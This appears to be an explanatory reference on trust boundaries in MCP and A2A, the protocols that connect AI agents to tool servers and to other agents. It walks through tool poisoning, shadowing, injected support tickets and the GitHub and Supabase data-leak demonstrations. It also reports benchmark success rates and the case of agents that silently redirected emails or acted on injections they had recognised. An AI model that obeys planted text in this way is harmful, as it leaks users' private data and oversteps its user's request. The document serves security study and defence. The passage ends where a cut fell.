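# Trust boundaries between AI agents, external tool servers and other agents (MCP and A2A)

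## What are MCP and A2A, and where do their trust boundaries lie?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards that connect AI agents to software that other people write and run. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads a request, asks for data or an action, and uses the result to decide what to do next. MCP links an agent to tools such as a database, a file store or a ticketing system. A2A links it to other agents, which may belong to other companies.

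A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot look up this morning's support tickets or issue a refund. The program around it supplies those abilities. It lists the available functions for the model, checks the output for a request to use one, makes the call, and adds the result to the model's next input. Before there was a shared standard, developers wrote a separate connector for every pairing of AI application and tool, which for N applications and M tools can mean N × M connectors. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes how MCP reduces this to N + M. Ten applications and 200 tools then need 210 implementations of one protocol instead of 2,000 connectors.

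Some work is poorly suited to being offered as a tool. A payments company, for example, may be willing to investigate a disputed charge but not to expose the ledger, fraud rules or model it uses. It would rather take on the job, ask a question or two along the way, and return a result. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gives this kind of work as the reason for a separate protocol, because ordinary programming interfaces are rigid and deterministic, whereas an agent makes choices during a long task.

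### History and adoption

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both MCP and A2A, the designers originally intended MCP to connect a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, to a server process on the same computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the protocol in early 2025, and remote servers soon came into use alongside local ones.

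Google introduced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and handed it over in June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. IBM's competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A that August, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, the payments company Block and others created the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to the new foundation. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

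The adoption figures come almost entirely from organisations that promote the protocols. On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since an automated build that fetches a library every night adds 30 a month. Even so, figures this large leave little doubt that MCP is widely used.

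The evidence for A2A is thinner. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations rose from about 50 to over 150 in a year, but this doesn't measure how many tasks pass between companies. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes a concrete deployment, in which Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Dougherty, a developer, recommends the protocol in the post *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026), but concedes that usage remains low and that the most advanced multi-agent work still takes place on one machine. It may be that many frameworks and cloud platforms support A2A but few developers yet use it to send tasks between companies.

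### A company assistant

One invented example will serve for the whole reference. A company gives its support staff an AI assistant. The assistant has three outside connections:

- a **ticket server**, which the ticketing vendor runs on the internet and which reads and answers customers' support tickets over MCP;
- a **code-repository server**, an open-source program that runs on the employee's own laptop and gives the assistant access to the company's source code over MCP;
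- a **billing agent**, which an outside payments firm operates and which investigates charges and prepares refunds over A2A.

A customer, Harrow Bikes, files a ticket saying it was charged twice. An employee asks the assistant to find out what happened and fix it. The assistant has to read the ticket, check the invoicing code for a bug, and ask the billing agent to issue the refund.

### One MCP tool call

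In MCP, the assistant is the host, the application that runs the model and holds the user's permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines the roles, states that the host creates one MCP client for each server. Each client is a component inside the host that exchanges messages with its server only. An MCP server can offer tools, which are functions the model may ask to run; resources, which are data to read, such as a log file; and prompts, which are reusable templates for common requests.

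The host can start a local server, such as the repository server, as a process on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server, such as the ticket server, receives the same messages over HTTP. In both cases the format is JSON-RPC, in which a request carries a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the reply repeats the identifier.

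To look up a ticket, the client first asks the ticket server for its tools, and the server returns a list with each tool's name, description and input schema. The host gives the model this list and the employee's request. The model produces a structured tool call, such as `search_tickets` with the customer's name as its argument. The host checks the call against its rules and may ask the employee to approve it. If the call passes, the client sends it to the server, which searches the ticket database and returns the ticket's text. The host adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again.

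The model never contacts the server directly. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) treat the host as the point where policy takes effect, because every call has to go through it. They also report that human approval is often the only defence at the host.

### What "stateless" means

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how these requests look on the wire. Under the previous version, dated 25 November 2025, a client had to open a session before it could do anything else. In shortened form, the ticket lookup took two requests:

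```
POST /mcp
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 41, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "company-assistant"},
            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25", "capabilities": {}}}

POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f20-a9c4
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 42, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_tickets",
            "arguments": {"customer": "Harrow Bikes"}}}
```

The server issued the session identifier in its answer to the first request, and every later request had to carry it. A busy vendor runs many copies of its server, so it had to route each client back to the copy that remembered the session, or keep a shared store of sessions for all of them. The new version needs one request:

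```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_tickets
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 42, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_tickets",
            "arguments": {"customer": "Harrow Bikes"},
            "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                        {"name": "company-assistant"}}}}
```

Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. The two new headers repeat the method and the tool name outside the message body, so a gateway (a checkpoint between agents and servers that logs, permits or blocks calls) can act on them without opening the body. Servers must reject a request whose headers don't match its body.

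Applications can still keep state between calls. In the Model Context Protocol project's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns its identifier, and the model passes that identifier back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. The project prefers this to hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another. However, other text in the model's context can then affect which identifier it sends.

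Two other changes affect trust. First, when a server needs input from the user during a call, such as confirmation before a deletion, it returns a list of questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Servers may request this input only while processing a client's request. Second, clients may keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period the server specifies. The revision also tightened the rules for logging in to servers and deprecated several older features, including "sampling", which let a server request text from the host's model. Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, so hosts and servers of both generations will coexist well into 2027.

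None of this alters what reaches the model. The tool descriptions and the ticket arrive in its context just as they did before July.

### One A2A task

After the assistant reads the ticket and finds the bug, it contacts the billing agent. In A2A, the assistant is now the client agent, which hands over a task, and the billing agent is the remote agent, which carries it out. Lotfi and colleagues divide the exchange into six stages.

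*Discovery.* The assistant fetches the billing agent's Agent Card, a JSON document at a fixed path on the payments firm's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the type of login it requires. The firm writes the card itself, and signing it is optional.

*Authentication.* The assistant logs in using the method specified in the card, such as an access token, which is a credential that permits certain actions at a certain service. The assistant sends the credential as part of the connection, outside the task message. The credential covers only this connection, so if the billing agent brings in another agent, those two authenticate to each other separately.

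*Initiation.* The assistant sends the billing agent a message with the details of the disputed charge. The billing agent can answer a simple question immediately, but it opens a task with an identifier and a state for anything that takes longer.

*Execution.* The task moves from "submitted" to "working". The assistant can follow it by asking for its state at intervals, holding a connection open for updates, or giving the billing agent a web address to post them to. Ghumare's guide compares these three methods.

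The billing agent may pause the task because it needs more information or another login. For example, it might find two similar invoices and ask which one Harrow Bikes disputes. The work resumes once the assistant answers. The protocol doesn't limit how many times this can happen.

*Termination.* The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task usually produces an artifact, here a refund statement, which the assistant reads and reports to the employee. Sending another message to a finished task produces an error, so further work needs a new task.

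### Why a language model weakens a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point where data, code or authority passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. Ordinary software guards these points by keeping commands separate from data. For example, a database never interprets a parameter as a command, so when a program passes it a customer's name as a parameter, the database stores the name even if it spells out a command to delete every record.

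A language model has no such separation. It receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the body of the ticket as text in one sequence. Developers can mark where each passage came from and train the model to give some passages more weight, but the model's response to those marks is learned behaviour, which sometimes fails. Gaire and colleagues write that in many MCP systems "context, metadata, and executable instructions coexist without strong isolation". They add that a developer of a conventional web interface decides in advance which call follows which, while with MCP the model decides as it runs, based on what it has just read. Anyone who can put text in front of the model therefore has some chance of influencing what the program does next.

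Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Harrow Bikes, or someone who has broken into its email account, could add a paragraph to the ticket asking the assistant to include a certain file from the company's repository in its reply. The employee asked only for a summary of the complaint, but the model may also follow the added instruction.

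If it does, the assistant has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Here, the assistant has access to the source code and the customer does not. The injection delivered the instruction, but the confused deputy problem concerns authority and can arise without any language model, for example when a server uses its own broad database rights on behalf of whoever sends it a request.

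MCP's design somewhat limits what a server can see. *Architecture* specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the ticket server receives only the arguments of calls addressed to it. But the host puts the results from all its servers into one model's context. A sentence from the ticket server can therefore lead the model to call the repository server, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

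### Where the boundaries lie

On the company assistant, six kinds of material cross a trust boundary.

| What crosses | Where in the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Server text | Tool names, descriptions and schemas pass from both MCP servers to the model | The ticketing vendor and the maintainers of the repository server |
| Third-party text | Tickets and code comments pass through the servers to the model | Customers and anyone who contributes code |
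| Server code | The repository server runs on the employee's laptop | The maintainers, and whoever can alter their releases |
| Credentials | Access tokens pass from the assistant to the ticket server and the billing agent | The company, until it sends them |
| Agent Card | The billing agent's account of itself passes to the assistant | The payments firm |
| Delegated task | Customer data goes out; questions and a refund statement come back | The company on the way out, the payments firm on the way back |

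Even an honest server can deliver unsafe text. The ticketing vendor may run its service well and still pass on whatever a stranger typed into a form. The repository server's code may be dangerous even when its text is harmless, because a local process can do anything the employee's account can do unless the host confines it, including things that never appear as a tool call. Agent Cards are more like tool descriptions than their format suggests. Ghumare notes that another agent reads the list of skills when deciding where to send work, so the firm that wants the work also writes the text used to make that decision.

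The main difference between a remote agent and a tool server is that more of the remote agent's work is hidden from the host. When the assistant checks the invoicing code through the repository server, the host can see, refuse and record each call. When the assistant hands the refund to the billing agent, the host sees only the outgoing message, some changes of state and the result. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes a principle of this "opaque execution", under which agents can work together without having to share their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. This protects the payments firm's secrets, but the protocol gives the company no way to check whether the billing agent consulted the ledger, passed the customer's details to a fourth party, or invented the refund statement.

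The host controls which calls it makes to an MCP server and what it puts in them, but once the customer's name reaches the ticketing vendor's data centre, the host has as little information about what happens to it as it has about the billing agent's work. Lotfi and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply for a server like this when they describe MCP servers as subordinate providers "under full host control". The choice of protocol also doesn't determine how much happens behind the connection. Developers can offer a whole agent as an MCP server, as Gaire and colleagues note, and a typical A2A agent will call MCP servers of its own. The billing agent may also have a ticket server containing text written by strangers, and the assistant would receive only the final refund statement.

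## How can a malicious tool server steer the model and its user?

A hostile server can influence the model before the employee asks for anything, because the host collects the server's tool descriptions as soon as it connects. Suppose some customers pay in euros, so the employee connects the company assistant to a fourth server, a free currency converter from a public directory. The server's author wants to read the company's correspondence.

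### Tool poisoning and shadowing

When the client requests the new server's tool list, the server returns one tool, `convert_currency`. Its description begins with an accurate sentence about exchange rates, followed by a claim that compliance requires every reply to a customer to also go to a specific outside address. The host puts this description into the model's context alongside those from the ticket and repository servers.

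Later the employee asks the assistant to tell Harrow Bikes that its refund is on the way, which requires no currency conversion. The model correctly chooses the ticket server's reply tool, but it enters the outside address in the field for copies. The host allows the call because it is permitted and goes to a trusted server, and the ticket server sends the copy. The log contains one call, to the ticket server, because the converter never ran.

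This is tool poisoning, an indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description. It works even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads all the descriptions whenever it decides what to do. The example also shows shadowing, in which one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool. Nothing in the model's context restricts a description's influence to its own tool.

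In another form of the attack, the model does call the poisoned tool. The attacker gives the tool an extra parameter with a harmless name and writes a description that leads the model to fill that parameter with the contents of a private file. The call then sends the file to the attacker.

### The disclosure of April 2025

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, about four months after MCP's release. They ran two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

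In the first, a hostile server offered a tool for adding two numbers that also took an extra text parameter. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. It sent both through the extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded dialog hid the key.

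In the second experiment, a shadowing attack, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile server whose only tool was described as adding numbers. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and didn't mention the change in its messages to the user.

Invariant Labs says Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier are also susceptible, though both experiments ran on Cursor. It also warns that a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. The experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

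### MCPTox

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large measurement of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They collected 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers, used language models to write poisoned tools to place alongside them, and checked the results by hand. Each test case pairs a harmless request with one poisoned tool. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

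For each case, the researchers put all the tool descriptions into the model's standing instructions, gave it the request and recorded which call it produced. They counted a success only when the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action, and a failure when it called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates somewhat understate how often a description influenced the model.

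The cases fall into three types:

- The user asks for something the poisoned tool seems to offer, such as the time, and the model first reads a private file with another tool. This worked in 36.7% of cases on average.
- The poisoned tool poses as a background check, and the model reads a private file before an ordinary file operation. This worked in 26.7%.
- The model makes the call the user wanted but alters one argument, such as an email's recipient. This worked in 46.7%.

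Wang and colleagues suggest that the altered argument works best because the call still matches the request in everything except one value.

They tested 16 models: o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4, Gemma 2, a Mistral model, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen3. They ran the Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The attacks' average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe newer models.

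The results on wording are less dated. Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned tool description states when to act, what to do and why it is necessary. They also tested attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, by moving them into descriptions. Those texts, which state only the action, succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-written descriptions. A low success rate with one set of texts may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with a better-written set.

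### The comparison of clients

MCPTox leaves out the application around the model, which might check descriptions or warn the user. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the New York Institute of Technology tested seven applications in November 2025 for their paper *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They call the applications clients, though each is a complete host.

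They used four poisoned tools. The first was a near copy of Invariant Labs' adding tool. The second claimed priority over all other tools to log everything the user did. The third led the model to show a link with a disguised destination, and the fourth led it to download and run a script. "Partial" in the table means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

| Application | Read private files | Log tool use | Disguised link | Remote script |
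|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, and that the same model can be safe in one application and unsafe in another. Their experiment doesn't isolate the client's effect well, because the clients didn't all run the same model. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline ran it alongside a Grok model, but Cursor used its default mix of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Cursor's four failures could therefore come from the application,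 the models or both. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the file-reading refusals in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to the model.

Some of the study's labels also need careful interpretation. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the disguised link because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found that such a link could not appear. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly instructed to, so the poisoned description may be only part of the cause. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) criticises the study for not measuring which client defences actually stop the attack. This seems fair, since Huang and colleagues infer each defence from the behaviour they observed and didn't switch any off to see what changed.

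Huang and colleagues' observations of the interfaces are more reliable. Five of the seven applications accepted tool descriptions without an automatic check, and the other two checked them only partly. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long arguments. Huang and colleagues also report that the MCP specification doesn't require a host to validate the descriptions it receives.

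### Results on models from 2026

In a more recent study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) separate the model from the software around it more cleanly. They ran 18 models through 12 setups on 22–24 July 2026. Eleven used frameworks, the libraries developers use to build hosts, and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Each test connected the model to an honest server with file and web tools and to a hostile server that presented one of 45 attack scenarios. They planted a fake secret in a folder and ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's.

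Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 24.3% for GLM-5, 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

The 2,113 attacks counted as successful varied in severity. In 742 of them, the attacker's web server received a request, and in 255 of those the request contained the secret. In another 290, the model read the planted file but sent nothing. In most of the rest, the model called a tool on the hostile server and named the attacker's address, but the tool only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so the number of thefts is probably higher than 255 but lower than 2,113.

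More capable models are no longer easier to attack as a general rule, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that they often were. The newest Claude models did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 14.5%, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli think that the effort each company puts into safety training explains these differences better than model size or age. They concede that their scenarios come from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

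The frameworks made little difference. Nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected the tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, and AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completes the outgoing call. Neither behavior was designed to stop poisoning. For someone building a host from one of these libraries, the choice of model therefore matters much more than the choice of library. Finished applications such as Cursor add their own instructions and approval dialogs, which this study didn't test, so Huang and colleagues could still be right about those applications.

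Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain answered that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control the server and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Microsoft's position makes sense for a server that the company wrote itself, but not for one from a public directory, such as a currency converter.

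Less conspicuous attacks do better against recent models. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, kept the agent program fixed and varied only the model. Two of their 25 attack types rely on poisoned descriptions: one alters an argument of the user's call, and the other induces a needless call beforehand. (The attack they label "tool poisoning" is something else, a fabricated validation result.)

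| Model | Altered argument | Needless extra call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 100% | 80% |

Each figure is based on 15 trials. The altered argument worked against GPT-5.5 only once in each of two other runs of five trials, so I wouldn't rely much on its 67% figure. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 is too wide to attribute to the small number of trials.

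GPT-5.5 may be at 12.4% in one study and as high as 80% in the other because the studies tested different kinds of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli mainly tested attempts to send a secret to an unfamiliar address, which a model can recognise as theft. An altered argument or an extra lookup looks more like ordinary work. This explanation would fit the MCPTox result on altered arguments, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

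### Descriptions written to win selection

A tool description can help an attacker even if it contains no hidden instructions. In preference manipulation, the server's author writes the description so that the model picks that tool over competing ones. Suppose the converter's author adds a ticket-search tool and describes it as the official and most accurate one. The model may then send searches there instead of to the ticket server, which would let the author see customers' names and return invented tickets.

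The logging tool that Huang and colleagues tested used a crude method, a description that claimed the highest priority. Cursor ran the tool before others, so it recorded the user's prompts. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a more systematic attack, ToolHijacker, which treats the wording of a tool's documentation as an optimisation problem, so an attacker does not have to guess which text will be persuasive.

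Newer models seem to resist persuasive tool descriptions somewhat better, though the evidence comes from a related technology. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages register for an AI agent. In one test of persuasive descriptions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the malicious tool 74% of the time on average, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models averaged 94% and 100% in two tests where the attack depended on the tool's presence rather than its wording.

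Birhan and colleagues tested a related trick, a tool that imitates a legitimate one. The trick worked on eight of the nine models in exactly 60% of trials, which suggests that the scenarios determined the outcome more than the choice of model did.

Preference manipulation is difficult to forbid because honest vendors also want the model to choose their tools. "Fast and reliable" is a normal product description, and a scanner that looks for suspicious commands would find none in it.

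### Sampling, elicitation and MCP Apps

Three other MCP features let a server reach the host's model or its user during a task. None of the benchmarks above measured attacks through these features, so the conclusions below are inferred from their design.

**Sampling**, which MCP deprecated in July, lets a server send prompts to the host's model. A hostile server could use it to run its own work at the company's expense, or to extract information that the host had included in the model's context. A later addition allowed tool use during sampling, so the server's prompt could also lead to tool calls. Model Context Protocol states that a correct implementation needs human approval, and cites the resulting complexity as one reason few clients adopted the feature. Approval helps only if the employee reads the prompt and understands what it might extract. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*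 (2026) extends July's limit on questions to the user to cover sampling, so a server can send a prompt only in reply to a call.

**Elicitation** lets a server ask the user a question through the host. A hostile server could use this for phishing. Halfway through a conversion, for example, it could ask the employee to "confirm" the password for the ticketing system, and the question would appear inside an application the employee trusts.

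Model Context Protocol (2026) provides two modes for these questions. In form mode, the host displays a form and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page and answers there. According to Vercel, a cloud hosting company, the July specification prohibits form mode for passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials. These must go through the browser because, according to Model Context Protocol, the MCP client should never handle them.

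That rule protects the user from a careless server, but a hostile one can break it, so the host has to help the user spot the deception. The June 2025 specification, in a copy kept by the server directory Glama, recommended that applications show which server is asking and let users review and change their answers before sending them. In URL mode, the host can't see what the web page asks for. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that bases its elicitation rules on MCP's, requires the client to show the site's address and get consent before opening it. An employee who doesn't know the ticketing vendor's real address could still type the password into a copy of its login page.

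**MCP Apps** let a server supply part of the interface, such as a chart or booking form, inside the host. Model Context Protocol (2026) made them an official extension. The host displays the server's page in a sandboxed frame, which separates it from the rest of the application. Tools declare their page templates in advance, so the host can inspect them before anything runs. Any action the page triggers must go through the same logging and consent steps as a direct tool call.

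These measures restrict what the page can do, but the server still controls what the page shows. The converter's page could display a false exchange rate, or put the label "Cancel" on a button that sends a payment request. In the second case, the host would then show its own consent prompt, and the employee would have to notice that the prompt describes a payment.

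## What if an honest server returns an attacker's text?

The ticketing vendor in the company example can run an honest service with accurate tool descriptions and still deliver an indirect prompt injection, because its server returns whatever a customer wrote in a ticket.

Vetting the server doesn't prevent this, because the server itself is honest and a stranger types the dangerous text into a form weeks after the review. The server can't easily filter the text out either, since support tickets are supposed to contain requests. "Please send the corrected invoice to our new accounts address" could come from a customer who has moved offices or from a thief.

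The damage the text can do depends on the user's permissions, because the assistant acts with them. The same injected paragraph is a nuisance if the assistant can read only one customer's tickets, but a serious threat if it can also open the repository and send messages.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub also publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and code, and propose changes on the user's behalf.

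In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how an outsider could exploit this arrangement. They set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details about the account's fictional owner. Acting as the attacker, they filed an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

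Then, acting as the owner, they connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's server and asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

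The attack didn't need a bug in the server. According to Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. The outsider was allowed to file an issue, and the owner's permissions covered every other step. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. An attentive owner could have noticed that a question about a public repository had led to a request to read a private one. But the researchers say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though they didn't measure how many. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the researchers' view that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action carefully.

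Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the demonstration when the agent first tried to open a private repository. The rule would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one repository to another.

The researchers argue that safety training is not enough, since it failed in their demonstration even though Claude 4 Opus was a new and carefully trained model at the time. Their company offers a product that enforces rules like this one, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The demonstration shows that the training could fail, but not how often.

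### A support ticket that reads the database

Supabase hosts databases for other companies and provides an MCP server that lets an agent query them. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis described an attack that begins with a support ticket, much like the one in the company example.

The database used row-level security, rules that limit each user to certain rows, so a customer could see only their own messages. The developer's agent, running in Cursor, connected through an account called `service_role`. Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this account bypasses all the row-level rules.

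The attacker submitted a support message containing instructions. When the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent read the message and retrieved private data from elsewhere in the database. It then wrote the data into a text field that the attacker could see, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The attacker's customer account never exceeded its permissions. If the agent had connected through an account with the same permissions, the attacker would have obtained nothing new. A read-only connection would have let the agent read the data but not write it to that field.

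Neither case had a victim. Invariant Labs attacked its own demonstration account, and General Analysis built a test scenario. In later papers, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026, *MCPThreatHive*) list the GitHub case under "real-world incidents", and Gaire and colleagues describe the Supabase case the same way. *MCPThreatHive* also says that the GitHub data came from other users' sessions, but it came from the one demonstration account.

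The demonstrations show that the attack can work in software people use, but they aren't evidence that criminals carry it out. Such an attack would be hard to detect, because the log would contain only calls the user's account had permission to make.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", set out when an agent is open to data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three ingredients:

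- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker.

GitHub's server supplied all three in the demonstration, and so did Supabase's. Willison also lists similar findings in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others since 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data could take out. But he argues that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different sources, as MCP encourages.

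For example, suppose the company restricts the ticket server so that, while working on a Harrow Bikes ticket, the company assistant can retrieve only Harrow Bikes' tickets. The assistant then reads untrusted text and can reply to the customer, but it has nothing to disclose that the customer doesn't already know. Suppose also that only employees can add to the code repository, and that the repository server has no tool for sending data out. An attacker couldn't use either server alone to steal data.

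| Connected servers | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket server, restricted to one customer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repository server | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Once the employee connects both servers, a paragraph in the ticket can lead the model to read a source file through the repository server and paste it into a reply through the ticket server. Neither vendor has done anything wrong, and neither can see the full path the data takes. Without the restriction, the ticket server would be unsafe even on its own, because it also holds other customers' tickets.

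A host that judges each call separately can miss this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a database query followed by an email. Each tool may comply with its own security policy, yet together they send confidential records to someone who shouldn't have them. To catch this, the host has to track where the email's contents came from.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) surveyed MCP servers for tools that could play a part in such a chain. The paper's three stages match Willison's ingredients: one tool brings in the attacker's text, another collects private data and a third discloses it. It found that 27.2% of servers expose at least one exploitable tool. Development and testing servers ranked highest for collecting private data, and communication and email servers for disclosing it. The servers in that 27.2% aren't necessarily faulty. An email server has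 to be able to send email, and that ability becomes dangerous only in combination with other tools.

Stolen information can leave by routes that are hard to spot. Willison notes that a tool can pass it on by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. If the assistant's window displays images from any website, the model can put a customer's details in the address of an image on the attacker's web server, which receives them when the window loads the image. Removing the ticket server's reply tool would therefore not be enough to prevent a leak.

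The trifecta describes only data theft. A ticket that persuades the assistant to request a refund for a correct charge causes a loss without disclosing any private data. Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents data theft however persuasive the attacker's text is, while a more resistant model only makes theft less likely. But the assistant's job is to answer tickets with the help of the company's code, so the company can't remove any ingredient without giving up part of that job.

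### How often current models follow injected instructions

Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three ingredients. The best models have since become much harder to trick. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, provides the most useful evidence because it applies the same kind of test to models from several developers. The figures below show how often at least one of up to 15 injection attempts succeeded.

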